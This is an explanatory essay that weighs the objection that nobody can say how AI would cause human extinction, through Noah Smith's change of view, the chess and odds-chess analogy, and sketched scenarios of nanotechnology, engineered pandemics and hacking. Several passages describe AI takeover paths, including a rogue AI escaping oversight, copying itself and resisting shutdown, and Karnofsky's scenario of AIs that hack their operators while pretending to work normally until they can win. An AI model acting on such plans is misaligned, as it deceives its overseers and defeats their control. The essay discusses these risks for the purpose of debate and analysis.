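# The objection that nobody can explain how AI would actually kill everyone

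## What does the objection say, and who makes it?

Some AI researchers warn that artificial intelligence could cause human extinction. A common reply is that nobody can explain how this would happen, or that there are too many people in too many places for anything to kill them all. The reply goes back at least to 2023, just after ChatGPT had made the warnings newsworthy, and it reached a much larger audience in September 2026.

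A resignation set off the September debate. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, 27, left the AI industry after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, and accused both of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on getting AI to pursue the goals people intend, answered that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Coxon's post had drawn 169 million views by the time *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduced it a week later. *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (Ball) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable" on television. Ball himself thinks the AI industry has imposed the story that AI could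 kill everyone on the rest of us. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) cites a poll with roughly 2,300 responses in which 64% thought it likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival, and adds that critics have accused the firm behind the poll of asking leading questions.

These numbers don't show how AI would kill everyone. Axios, in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, asked the question many readers must have had: "So how would AI kill us all, exactly?" It answered that people might use AI to make biological or chemical weapons. Or a rogue AI might escape human oversight, copy itself, resist shutdown, and then cripple infrastructure with a cyberattack or "centralize power in a way that would bring down civilization". These answers briefly name possible routes but barely explain them, and the one about centralizing power doesn't mention anyone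 dying.

A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every mental task, including science, planning and persuasion. A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers did not intend. It need not be hostile, since indifference to people could be enough. An AI takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over what happens to humanity, whether or not people die. Extinction means the death of every human being, not mass death or the collapse of civilisation. The objectors want to hear a mechanism, which is a chain of physical steps leading from an AI's outputs to people's deaths.

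People on both sides blur these outcomes. Axios points out that "doom" means literal extinction to some speakers and loss of control to others. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026), who defends the warnings, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which over half gave at least a 10% chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". That figure doesn't show how much of the 10% is for extinction. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Sebastian Benthall (2026) criticises similar wording from another researcher and asks what outcome could be similar. The blurring damages the argument, because a sceptic who asks how everyone dies and hears how AI might come to run things concludes that the other side has dodged the question.

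### Four claims under one name

The objection itself is also several things. At least four different claims go by the same slogan:

1. Nobody has described a mechanism.
2. People have described mechanisms, but none of them is plausible.
3. A risk for which nobody can give a mechanism does not deserve belief.
4. Humans are too numerous and too dispersed for AI to kill every one of them.

Michael Shermer, who hosts a podcast for *Skeptic* magazine, wrote in 2023 that he had read the "AI doomsayer lit" and saw no pathway from AI to extinction, which is close to saying that nobody has described a mechanism. In November 2026 he devoted an episode, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, to the psychologist Steven Pinker's case against the warnings.

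Taken literally, the claim is false. *AI 2027*, an April 2025 forecast by the AI Futures Project, ends with an AI releasing biological weapons in major cities and sending drones after the survivors. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best known of the people who expect AI to kill everyone, sketched an AI that orders proteins by email and gets an unwitting human to mix them into the beginnings of a microscopic factory. There are many other such scenarios. Shermer has read the literature and presumably knows this, so the charitable reading is that he found stories but did not think they amounted to a pathway.

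The computer scientist Scott Aaronson put that better in the same year. He wrote that the causal story running from the training of some future GPT model to the sudden death of his children had "a few too many gaps" for his "aging, inadequate brain". He accepts that a story exists but objects to the links between its steps. If such stories exist, the remaining dispute is about whether they are any good. Aaronson kept listening to the other side, and in February 2026 he announced that he would host a talk by Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky (Aaronson, 2026).

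Pinker is the most prominent person to say that the scenarios in which AI kills everyone are not plausible. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, stands by calling most such scenarios "preposterous", starting with the AI that uses our bodies as raw material for paperclips. Two months later Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, reprinted the bioweapons-and-drones ending of *AI 2027*, which Alexander had co-written, under the heading "Really? Really?" The heading quotes Alexander, who had said he would like to read Pinker's sentences aloud on a stage and ask that after each one.

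Besides ridicule, Pinker offers an argument, which Alexander (2026) quotes and answers in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. Pinker holds that any intelligent system is good at solving some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. If he is right, an AI could not produce a perfect plague by thought alone. Somebody would have to test it, and cells grow no faster when the experimenter is more intelligent. Alexander replies that each generation of GPT models has been more intelligent than the last, and that nobody has a compelling reason to put the ceiling at the human level. That seems a good answer to someone who doubts that superintelligence will arrive, but it doesn't settle how much a superintelligence could do without slow experiments, which is the part of Pinker's argument that bears on how AI could kill everyone.

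The writer Rob Archer makes a more down-to-earth version of the objection in *So AI Is Going to Kill Us All. How, Exactly?* (Archer, 2026). AI is software, so to kill people it would need a way to act in the physical world. Archer considers robots, and points out that a robot army would require steel, batteries, semiconductors, mines, refineries and chip factories. Humans would presumably notice someone building all this, and they could destroy it. An AI that managed to kill nearly everyone would also lose the workers who maintain its power supply, unless it already had the robots, in which case Archer asks again who built them. He admits that none of this proves a superintelligence could not find a way, but he objects that people hear "superintelligent" and think "omnipotent".

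The claim that nobody should believe in a risk without a mechanism is of a different kind, because it is about what counts as a reason. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a steady critic of the rush to build AI, told the news agency AFP in 2023 that he was not personally that concerned about extinction, "at least for now", "because the scenarios are not that concrete" (Jammot, 2023, *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*). He did not say the risk was zero.

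Benthall gives the thought some structure with a formula from risk analysis:

R = H × E × V

Here R is the risk, H the probability of some hazard, E the value of whatever is exposed to it, and V how vulnerable that thing is. In warnings about extinction, E is enormous because it covers all human life from some date in the next decade until the sun burns out. But the hazard is given only as "AI", which Benthall considers far too vague to assign a probability to. Without knowing what the hazard is, you also can't say how vulnerable people are to it, so H and V are both unknown, and a large E doesn't make up for that. Some of those who give odds partly agree. Hinton, whose own figure is between 10% and 20%, told CNN that anyone estimating such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", Axios reports.

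Still, even if nobody can describe the hazard, it doesn't follow that there is none unless we assume that people looking for a real danger would see it in advance. Yudkowsky disputes that assumption with his well-known answer that you can be sure of losing to a far better chess player without foreseeing the moves.

The remaining argument is that people are too numerous and too widely spread for AI to kill them all. Archer writes that there are "an awful lot of us", on islands, ships, mountains and military bases as well as in cities. In Scientific American, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, put the argument as a hypothesis for a team to test: humans are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed". Luke Kemp, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, makes a similar point about extinction in general. In Scientific American's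 *Will Humans Ever Go Extinct?*, he says that anyone relying on a single event to kill everybody has "to write sci-fi", and that a combination of disasters is more likely to do it. Someone can hold this view and still accept the claims about engineered plagues. Archer can easily imagine AI helping to bring down civilisation, but doubts that it would kill every survivor.

### The same complaint from the other side

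People who take the danger seriously also want more detail. Some of them describe a tiring exchange in which someone asks how AI would kill everyone and is told that the method doesn't matter. Someone else then offers a scenario, perhaps involving nanobots, and when a critic finds holes in it, the critic is told that they have missed the point. Dubber and Lazar wrote in 2025 that researchers mostly describe loss of control in vague, a priori terms, and that showing a catastrophe is conceivable doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

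Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome between 10% and 25%. But in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he complains that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices rose to the top, talked in a way reminiscent of religion or science fiction, and called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He is criticizing tone and lack of evidence more than missing mechanisms, though these faults tend to go together. Missing mechanisms also matter in practice, because a laboratory can screen orders for dangerous DNA, and an electricity company can harden its network, only if somebody has first identified DNA orders or electricity networks as a means of attack.

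### Noah Smith, 2023 and 2026

The economist and blogger Noah Smith is worth following closely, because he made the objection carefully, in writing, and then took part of it back. Smith (2023), in *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race*, deals with large language models (LLMs), the text-trained systems behind ChatGPT, and says there is "just no plausible mechanism" by which they could end humanity. He began from the other end, with a list of ways humanity could die in a fairly short time:

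- nuclear war
- bioweapons
- other catastrophes on that scale, such as an asteroid strike
- mass suicide
- extermination by robots
- major environmental catastrophe

Then he asked how a language model could bring about any of them. He argued that nobody sane would let a chatbot's text launch missiles, and that a government foolish enough to automate the launch would use some other kind of program. Robots, in his view, do not act by reading prose. A chatbot could teach terrorists to make weapons, but only from material on the web or in books, which a determined terrorist could find anyway. That left persuasion, but he thought that cults and despots already do that, and that a chatbot's first attempts would put everyone on guard.

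Smith's argument rests on four premises: language models only talk, they act only when a person prompts them, they cannot work a robot, and they offer nothing that a good search engine does not. He wrote that a future AI with general abilities "might indeed kill us all", so his argument, even if sound, covered only the models of the day. Commenters told him that hardly anyone in AI safety feared those models.

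Smith revised his view in *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (2026), published that February, shortly after his post *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (13 February 2026). He still thinks he was right about the chatbots of early 2023, but he says he missed that computer code is also a language, and that models would learn to write and run it from start to finish without a human at each step.

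So the premise that language models only talk no longer holds. The premise about prompting mostly no longer holds either. A person may still give the first order, but the system then carries out a long chain of actions alone. Smith never formally withdraws the comparison with search engines, but he cites a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories on which PhD virologists averaged 22.1% in their own specialities and OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%. It is hard to see how a search engine could score that high.

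Now that those premises no longer hold, Smith sees two routes. One is starvation, which was not on his 2023 list. He argues that farm machinery runs on software, that AI will soon write most of that software, and that an AI that disabled it could leave people hungry within weeks, with few human programmers left who could repair it. He ranks this risk fairly low because he expects there to be many competing AIs and thinks people could use one to fix what another had broken. He worries most about engineered viruses. In his scenario, a terrorist strips the safeguards from a capable AI, has it design viruses that spread widely before they kill, and has it hack automated laboratories to make them. Bioweapons were already on his 2023 list, but at the time he saw no way for a language model to obtain them. Belshaw reports in *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time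 soon* that Claus Wilke, who has designed viruses computationally, thinks Smith does not know the biology.

In February 2026, Smith still thought extermination by robots was remote, but for a new reason. In 2023 he had said a language model could not direct a robot at all. Now he said that robotics was rudimentary and that AI would need humans to do physical work for years to come, an objection that could stop holding as robotics improves. He also kept the view, from his earlier *My thoughts on AI safety*, that superintelligence as such is not very frightening. That view rests on the AI's motives rather than its abilities, since he expects a mind that advanced to prefer coexistence to genocide.

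This history is a problem for anyone who treats a missing mechanism as grounds for disbelief. Smith looked for one methodically and found none, but three years later he was losing sleep over an item from his own list. He concedes that he probably should have foreseen AI that writes code. This is a single case, and people retell it because he changed his mind. The threat he describes also comes from a human using AI as a tool, although once a virus has left the laboratory, its spread doesn't depend on who ordered it.

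It is easy to overstate how far Smith moved. In a later interview, *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, Shapira reminded him that he had recently put total extinction at 0.1%. Smith now gave about 10%, but for either extinction or the collapse of civilisation. That figure is weakly supported. Smith had questioned several chatbots, which began at 1.5%, and "badgered" them until they reached 10%. He partly blamed his earlier calm on Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who he said had kept him thinking about paperclip-making superintelligences instead of more realistic dangers. When Shapira asked whether anyone would live through his 10% scenario, he said "Survivors, yes," though a little later he sketched a story in which an angry teenager with a hundred candidate viruses wipes out the human race.

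## Can you know you would lose without knowing how?

Yudkowsky's chess answer predates the current debate. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) asks what he believes about Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, that he doesn't believe about "Mr. G", a grandmaster who is no contender for the world title. Yudkowsky plays too weakly to foresee Kasparov's moves. If he had to guess one, he would name whatever move looked best to him, and he would name the same move for Mr. G.

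He answers that he expects Kasparov to win if the two play each other. The prediction is vague, because a vast number of final positions count as wins for Kasparov, but a draw or a loss would prove it wrong. He compares it to visiting a city he doesn't know and having a friend drive him to the airport. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident of arriving because he knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the city. He doesn't even need to know where the drive starts.

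### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

You can expect to lose a chess game without knowing which moves will beat you. This can seem contradictory, because a game consists of its moves, so a probability for every move ought to give you a probability for the result. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on a reference site that Yudkowsky helped to create, addresses this with a thought experiment about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997. On each turn, you write down how likely you think each of Deep Blue's legal moves is. If there are 20 and you have no idea which it will choose, you can give each of them 5%. Now imagine another player, RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random using the probabilities you wrote down for Deep Blue. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and would think you had a good chance of beating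 RandomBlue.

You would also feel worse about your position if Deep Blue made a move you thought unlikely, because you would conclude that it had probably found something you missed. If RandomBlue made the same move, you would feel better, because you would assume it had drawn a bad move at random.

A made-up case shows how both sets of beliefs can be right. Suppose that in every position exactly one of the 20 moves is good, and you can't tell which. Then 5% is a reasonable forecast for each move, whichever player is choosing. Deep Blue finds the good move every time. RandomBlue finds it one time in 20, and the odds against it finding ten in a row are about ten trillion to one. You give each of Deep Blue's possible moves a 5% chance because you can't identify the good one, but Deep Blue can.

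A reasoner with unlimited computing power would never be in this situation. It would work through every possible game, see which moves win, and expect Deep Blue to play them. RandomBlue, using that better forecast, would then play as well as Deep Blue, and the two predictions of the result would agree. Yudkowsky and Soares give a similar explanation in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, an online supplement to their book, using the chess program Stockfish 17. Nobody can hold all the consequences of the rules of chess in mind, and the better player knows more of them than you do.

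Arbital uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for being less sure what a more capable agent will do but more sure that it will get what it wants. The term is named after Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who once tried to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. His editor rejected the story, saying "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

### How sure, and on what evidence

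In chess you can put a number on this confidence. The Elo system gives every player a rating, and if one player is rated d points above another, that player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a gap of 400 points this is 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and for 800 points it is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal applies the formula to a game between an amateur rated about 1100 (titotal's own level) and Stockfish 14, with an estimated rating of 3549. The gap of 2,449 points gives the amateur roughly one chance in 1.3 million. In titotal's view, the true chance is probably even lower, about the same as the chance of stumbling on a bug in the program.

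You can do this calculation without understanding any of Stockfish's moves, but you need ratings, which are calculated from the results of past games. Humanity has never played a superintelligence, so there are no results from which to calculate the rating difference, d.

The chess reply therefore shows that you can know you would lose without knowing how, but it leaves open whether this reasoning applies to AI. Chess meets four conditions that the real world may not: you know what your opponent wants, you know it is better than you at this particular game, the game is complex enough for it to find moves you would never think of, and your opponent doesn't start from a hopeless position.

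### What the opponent wants

The chess analogy assumes an opponent that is already against us and whose goal we know, since Kasparov wants checkmate. Nobody knows what a future AI will want. Arbital's partial answer is that we can sometimes be surer of an agent's methods than of its goals. If we found a huge alien machine full of superconducting cables, we could guess that it was there to move electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. Similarly, we might expect an AI to gather energy and other resources whatever its goal.

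Still, an AI could gather energy, or even "win", without killing anyone. Chess has two players, and whatever one gains the other loses, but people and AIs might trade, ignore each other, or form several camps with humans and AIs in each.

So the analogy can't show that an AI *will* kill everyone. It is more useful for asking whether one *could*, because we can then assume that a superintelligence is trying to bring about a world without people and ask whether we should expect it to succeed.

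### Whether it is better at the relevant game

A superintelligence is cleverer than us by definition, but that doesn't settle how much its cleverness would help it in a struggle over the physical world. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can and should control. They also predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuasion, two skills that would be very useful in a takeover. A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, argues that some of these predictions have already proved wrong or soon will, and that the history of chess suggests such arguments won't hold up.

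The stronger player need not be better at everything. *Generalisation isn't actually that important* describes drawn positions that Stockfish rates as winning because it has extra material. Stockfish still beats every human. Having more players also doesn't automatically make up for a lack of skill. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* imagines all the world's grandmasters together choosing one move a day against AlphaZero, a chess program that DeepMind revealed in 2017. Nobody has tried this, but the essay predicts that AlphaZero would win every time.

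These are all facts or guesses about chess, and Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object to relying on analogies like this. They work at Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. Their essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, is a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book they say offers parables and analogies instead of evidence and devotes a third of its length to a story about a fictional AI. They call this theology. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from a real hostile superintelligence, but they want a theory that also makes testable predictions about the weaker AIs we already have. Without such predictions, they say, the theory is "functionally unfalsifiable".

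Most of their essay is about what AIs will want, but the complaint also applies to the chess reply, because Stockfish's record is evidence only about Stockfish. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum answered that some dangers won't appear until systems are very capable, and that a valid argument remains valid without data. That is true, but a valid argument can have false premises, and the premise that an AI this clever would beat us is a claim about the world that needs evidence.

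Defenders also say that endpoints can be easier to predict than the path to them. We can predict something about the climate in 2100, even though we can't predict the weather two months from now. But climate scientists also make predictions for 2040 and 2070, which we can check before 2100. The chess reply could be tested in a similar way. If it is right, AIs should overtake people in one open-ended contest after another, often by means the losers didn't see coming. If increasingly capable AIs kept losing such contests, that would count against it. The opposite belief, that people would keep the upper hand over a superintelligence, has no track record either, and Barnett and his co-authors' standard applies to it too.

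### Pinball and the room for surprise

Arbital concedes that the inference fails in a domain so simple and closed that we already know the best play. No superintelligence could beat a careful adult at noughts and crosses. The real world is at the other extreme, since we don't know all the rules. In Yudkowsky's example, an eleventh-century craftsman given the plans for an air conditioner might manage to build it, but the cold air would still surprise him because he doesn't know the physics that links pressure to temperature.

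Physics also imposes limits, however. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, an essay from the research group AI Impacts, Heninger (2023) calculates how far ahead anyone could predict the path of a ball bouncing without friction between three round disks.

Suppose two shots differ sideways by a tiny distance δ when they hit a disk of radius R. Because the disk is curved, they bounce off in directions that differ by an angle of at least 2δ/R. By the time they have travelled a distance L to the next disk, they are at least (2L/R)δ apart. Heninger takes R as 2 cm and L as 5 cm, so each bounce multiplies the error by 5 or more, and after N bounces:

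error ≥ 5^N × initial error

Nobody can place a ball more precisely than the width of an atom, about 10^−10 metres. Each bounce multiplies the error by five, so after twelve bounces it has grown about 244 million times, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so you can no longer say whether the ball will hit the next disk. Someone who can aim to within a tenth of a millimetre can foresee about three bounces, and aiming a million times more finely adds only about nine. Heninger concludes that more intelligence can't overcome this limit.

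The arithmetic is sound, but Heninger himself describes how good players avoid the chaotic part of the table. They catch the ball on a flipper and send it up a ramp that brings it back. The essayist Gwern, in the LessWrong discussion of *You can't predict a game of pinball*, replied that this concedes the point, because control doesn't require long forecasts. The hot gas in a fusion reactor would escape within milliseconds if left alone, but fast control systems hold it in place by correcting it continually. Someone who badly needed a high score could also open the back of the machine and switch it to operator mode. Another commenter added that an AI only has to beat people, which doesn't require overcoming the limits of physics.

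*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that if chaos made ambitious plans impossible, humans could not have carried out as many as they have. The important question is how much predictable structure in the world people have not yet exploited, and nobody has shown that only a little is left.

I think the pinball argument still counts against one sort of plan, in which an AI starts a long chain of events that it can't then observe or correct. It also somewhat supports Pinker's point that thought can't replace experiment.

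### Playing without a rook

Chess offers real data on the fourth condition, a position that isn't hopeless. At piece odds, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. titotal tried this against Stockfish, and Doggers's *Smerdon Beats Komodo 5-1 With Knight Odds* covers a 2020 match between a grandmaster and another leading program. The most recent results, in *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), come from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project with versions designed for odds play.

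| Program and handicap | Human opponent | Time per player | Program's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, no queen | titotal, about 1100 | casual play | lost 9 of 10 |
| Stockfish, two bishops fewer | titotal | casual play | about even |
| Stockfish, one rook fewer | titotal | casual play | won nearly all of about 50 |
| Komodo, one knight fewer | grandmaster David Smerdon | rapid | lost 5–1 |
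| Leela, one rook fewer | grandmasters in the world top 50 | mostly 3 min + 2 s a move | won 39, drew 11, lost 9 |
| Leela, one rook fewer | club players to masters, average 2166 | 90 min + 30 s a move | won 18, drew 8, lost 5 |
| Leela, no queen, against no knight | grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | 3 min + 1 s a move | lost 20–14 |

The Jerusalem games are the most informative, because the players had hours to think and could win prize money. Leela scored 22 points out of 31, or 71%. By the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a rating about 155 points above the average opponent's, so Leela without a rook played at about 2320, the level of a strong master. It ran on a home computer and played up to 12 games at once. No human won a rook-odds game with an accuracy score below 97%.

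Skill can make up for a lot of missing material, and the amount has grown quickly. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) reports that before 2023 even the best programs couldn't consistently beat players rated above 2000 when giving odds. An ordinary program assumes that its opponent will find the best reply, so when it starts a queen down, every move looks lost, and searching longer can make it play worse. In one of Joshi's tests at queen odds, a program using ordinary search won 35% of its games when it examined 800 positions per move, but only 25% when it examined 20,000. Joshi's method assumes that the opponent will keep making mistakes, and it won 58% and 82% at those settings. Much of Leela's strength at odds comes from anticipating human mistakes.

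Some of the online figures overstate Leela's strength. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* (Gillen, 2025, included in Gwern's *'AI chess' directory*) graphs games at handicaps ranging from two knights to a queen and two rooks. Gillen noticed winning a little more often than the data predicted, and suspects that people who start to win stop playing or choose a harder handicap, while people who are losing keep trying. Players also tend to copy Leela's fast pace, which makes them play worse.

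Greater skill can't overcome every handicap. A commenter on Gillen's post who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess reported beating Leela, after about ten attempts, when it started without its bishops and knights. With so few pieces left, Leela had few possible moves, and the beginner could check each one for danger. With a large enough handicap, chess leaves no more room for surprises than noughts and crosses. More time also helps the weaker side. Leela's rook-odds performance was about 600 rating points lower in long games than in blitz. The project estimates that in long games a player rated around 2400 would break even with an extra rook, and one rated around 2600 with an extra knight.

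An advantage is also worth more to someone who knows how to use it. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimates that an extra knight is worth about a thousand rating points to a player near international master level, but about 50 to an average eight-year-old. I think the value of humanity's soldiers, factories and power stations similarly depends on how well we can use them.

### Which handicap is ours?

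titotal thinks the real imbalance could be enormous if people discover a rogue AI early. The world's armed forces would be against it while it still depended on humans for electricity and servers, and "it's somewhat hard to outthink a missile". titotal also lists things that favour the cleverer side and that chess doesn't have, such as secrets, new technology and the chance to turn opponents against each other. Commenters answered that a capable AI would not reveal itself when it was weakest. In chess both players know that the game has begun.

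Barnett and his co-authors dispute the assumption that an AI opponent would be at full strength from the start. They say Microsoft is hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world, and they expect AIs to pass through a similar middle stage in which people can see problems and fix them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that dragons raised in captivity would roast their keepers once mature, however slowly they grew. The analogy isn't proof, but they have a serious point that good behaviour from an AI too weak to win is weak evidence of what it would do later. Humanity's head start is also changing. One commenter in the pinball discussion compared it to the extra stones a weaker player gets in the board game Go, and another replied that people are trying to give the AIs as many stones as they can.

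Nobody knows whether humanity's advantages would be enough to beat a smarter AI, and chess players' record of predicting handicap games suggests that intuition won't settle the question. Many experts expected Smerdon to lose heavily in 2020, but he won easily. Five years later, Leela was beating masters despite starting without a rook.

The chess reply refutes the inference from "nobody can describe the mechanism" to "there is no risk". By that reasoning, a beginner would be safe against Stockfish until somebody could list the moves that would beat him. The reply doesn't show that the risk is high or supply the probability that Benthall found missing. For that, someone would have to argue that AIs will become superhuman in the ways that matter, that one of them will aim at something fatal to us, and that it will start from a position it can win. titotal was answering Robert Miles, who makes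 AI safety videos and had said that the details of the fight don't matter because you can't expect to beat a superior opponent. Taken at face value, that implies Stockfish should have won at queen odds.

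## What concrete stories have been told, and do they hold up?

People have described several ways a superintelligence could beat humanity. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) lists an unstoppable disease, a nuclear war and a planet turned into paperclip factories. The more detailed stories mostly rely on molecular machines, engineered disease, hacking or robots.

### Nanotechnology

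Yudkowsky's story about proteins ordered by email comes from *AGI Ruin* (2022), which is on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit he co-founded. The proteins form a crude microscopic factory. It builds better machinery, which then builds "diamondoid bacteria" that run on sunlight and copy themselves using carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen from the air. The bacteria spread around the world on the jet stream, hide in people's blood and "strike on a timer", killing everybody at once. Yudkowsky offers this as a lower bound, meaning he thinks a superintelligence would find a method at least as effective.

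The story depends on molecular nanotechnology, hypothetical machines that build things, including copies of themselves, molecule by molecule. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nature already shows that such machines are possible. Algae are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide that can double their numbers in less than a day. Their ribosomes assemble proteins according to genetic instructions.

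Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that engineers could do much better than algae. Evolution can only reach designs through small changes that are each useful on their own. It also builds mostly with proteins, and the forces that hold a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. But proteins can make other materials, such as bone and wood, so a clever designer might use ribosomes to make proteins that build stronger tools, then use those tools to build even stronger ones. In *Nanosystems* (1992), the engineer Eric Drexler worked out what such machinery might do, and Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from it that tiny factories could double their numbers every hour.

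Algae are proof that microscopic self-copying factories can exist, but not that anyone can build diamond ones, and the attempts so far have gone badly. In the early 2000s Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration, which hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. One of the first tasks was to put a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface and leave them there. At that scale you can't just let go of something. The tool has to bond to the atoms, the atoms have to bond to the surface, and then the first bond has to break while the second holds. In an early simulation, the better of two tool designs pulled the atoms back up four times out of five. In a later simulation it succeeded every time, but nobody got far enough to find out which simulation was right.

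Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, ran the project's only experimental team. After ten months of work on diamond, the team had a few blurry images of the surface. It then moved to silicon, which is easier to handle, and flipped a tiny switch by mechanical force. Moriarty said in 2023 that the field was "a long, long, loooong way" from Yudkowsky's scenario, and that nobody had yet used these methods to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. Yudkowsky had guessed in 1999 that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010.

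This record shows that the work is hard for people, but one underfunded team's results are weak evidence of what a superintelligence could do. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* addresses that question more directly. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time because other people have already tested every chip on it. Nanomachines have no such tested parts. An AI could try to simulate them using known laws of physics, but exact calculations for a large system take far too much computing power, and approximations have to be checked against experiments. So the AI would need people running good laboratories to report how each prototype had failed.

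One commenter replied that the same reasoning would have led people in 2008 to say that even a superintelligence couldn't work out how proteins fold. AlphaFold 2, which is nowhere near superintelligent, predicts the shapes of most proteins well. This is a good reason to distrust claims that a scientific problem is too messy for AI. But AlphaFold 2 learned from a large database of protein structures that experimenters had spent decades measuring, and nobody has a database of working diamond machines. Its success also supports the view that experiments have to come first.

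Other commenters made the better point that an AI that reasons with fewer mistakes needs fewer experiments, and can choose designs that still work if some of its guesses are wrong. Nobody knows how many fewer. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* suggests choosing a specific technology, stating what the AI can do, and estimating how long the AI would take to develop that technology. A careful estimate of that kind would be more useful here than another comparison with algae. Yudkowsky and Soares say only that their "best guess" is that the testing would not take very long, and that their case doesn't depend on nanotechnology.

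### Engineered disease

Pathogens already copy themselves, spread and kill people, so a story about an engineered pandemic doesn't require a new kind of machine. This is probably why sceptics of other routes take this one more seriously. Smith worries about it most, and *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process* mentions pandemics as an easier way to kill all or almost all humans.

Critics attack the step from a design to a working disease. Pinker's point about experiments applies here, since a virus that looks deadly on a computer may do nothing in a person. Somebody also has to do the laboratory work, much of which depends on practical skill. The usual reply is that an AI could hire people, deceive them or talk them through the work, and that laboratories are becoming more automated.

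We can test how much AI helps people do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. This trial is more informative than a written exam, because although OpenAI's o3 had outscored PhD virologists on questions about laboratory problems, good answers apparently aren't enough to make a beginner competent at experiments.

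The trial is reassuring about amateurs using mid-2025 chatbots, but less so about later models, which are much more capable. A trial of this size could also miss a modest benefit from the chatbots. And an AI planning a pandemic would have no reason to recruit novices if it could pay or fool professionals. The trial is therefore weak evidence about a superintelligence, though it is a reason not to assume that knowledge is the only thing missing.

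Even a very deadly pandemic might leave survivors. It would also kill the people who keep the AI's computers running.

### Hacking, and strength in numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks AI could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), he imagines AIs that can do anything a skilled person can do from a computer. He asks how we would feel if a huge population of skilled people on another planet were trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet.

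He gets the huge population from the fact that training an AI takes far more computing than running it. He assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 calculations, and that running one copy takes 10^14 calculations per second. The computing used for training could then run the AI for:

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

That is enough for about 300 million copies to work for a year each, a workforce about 6% the size of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers.

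The estimate is very sensitive to its assumptions. If each copy needed ten times as much computing power, there would be 30 million of them, though that would still be a lot of tireless experts. Karnofsky is also relying on computing to become much cheaper by 2036, the date he uses, because 10^30 calculations would have cost about $10 trillion at 2021 prices.

In Karnofsky's story, the AIs find security holes in the companies that run them while pretending to work normally. They recruit human allies with money, threats or promises, and get them to rent property where the AIs can operate safely. From there they break into computer systems around the world, develop weapons and build military equipment. They mostly behave well until they can win, as rebels often do before a revolution.

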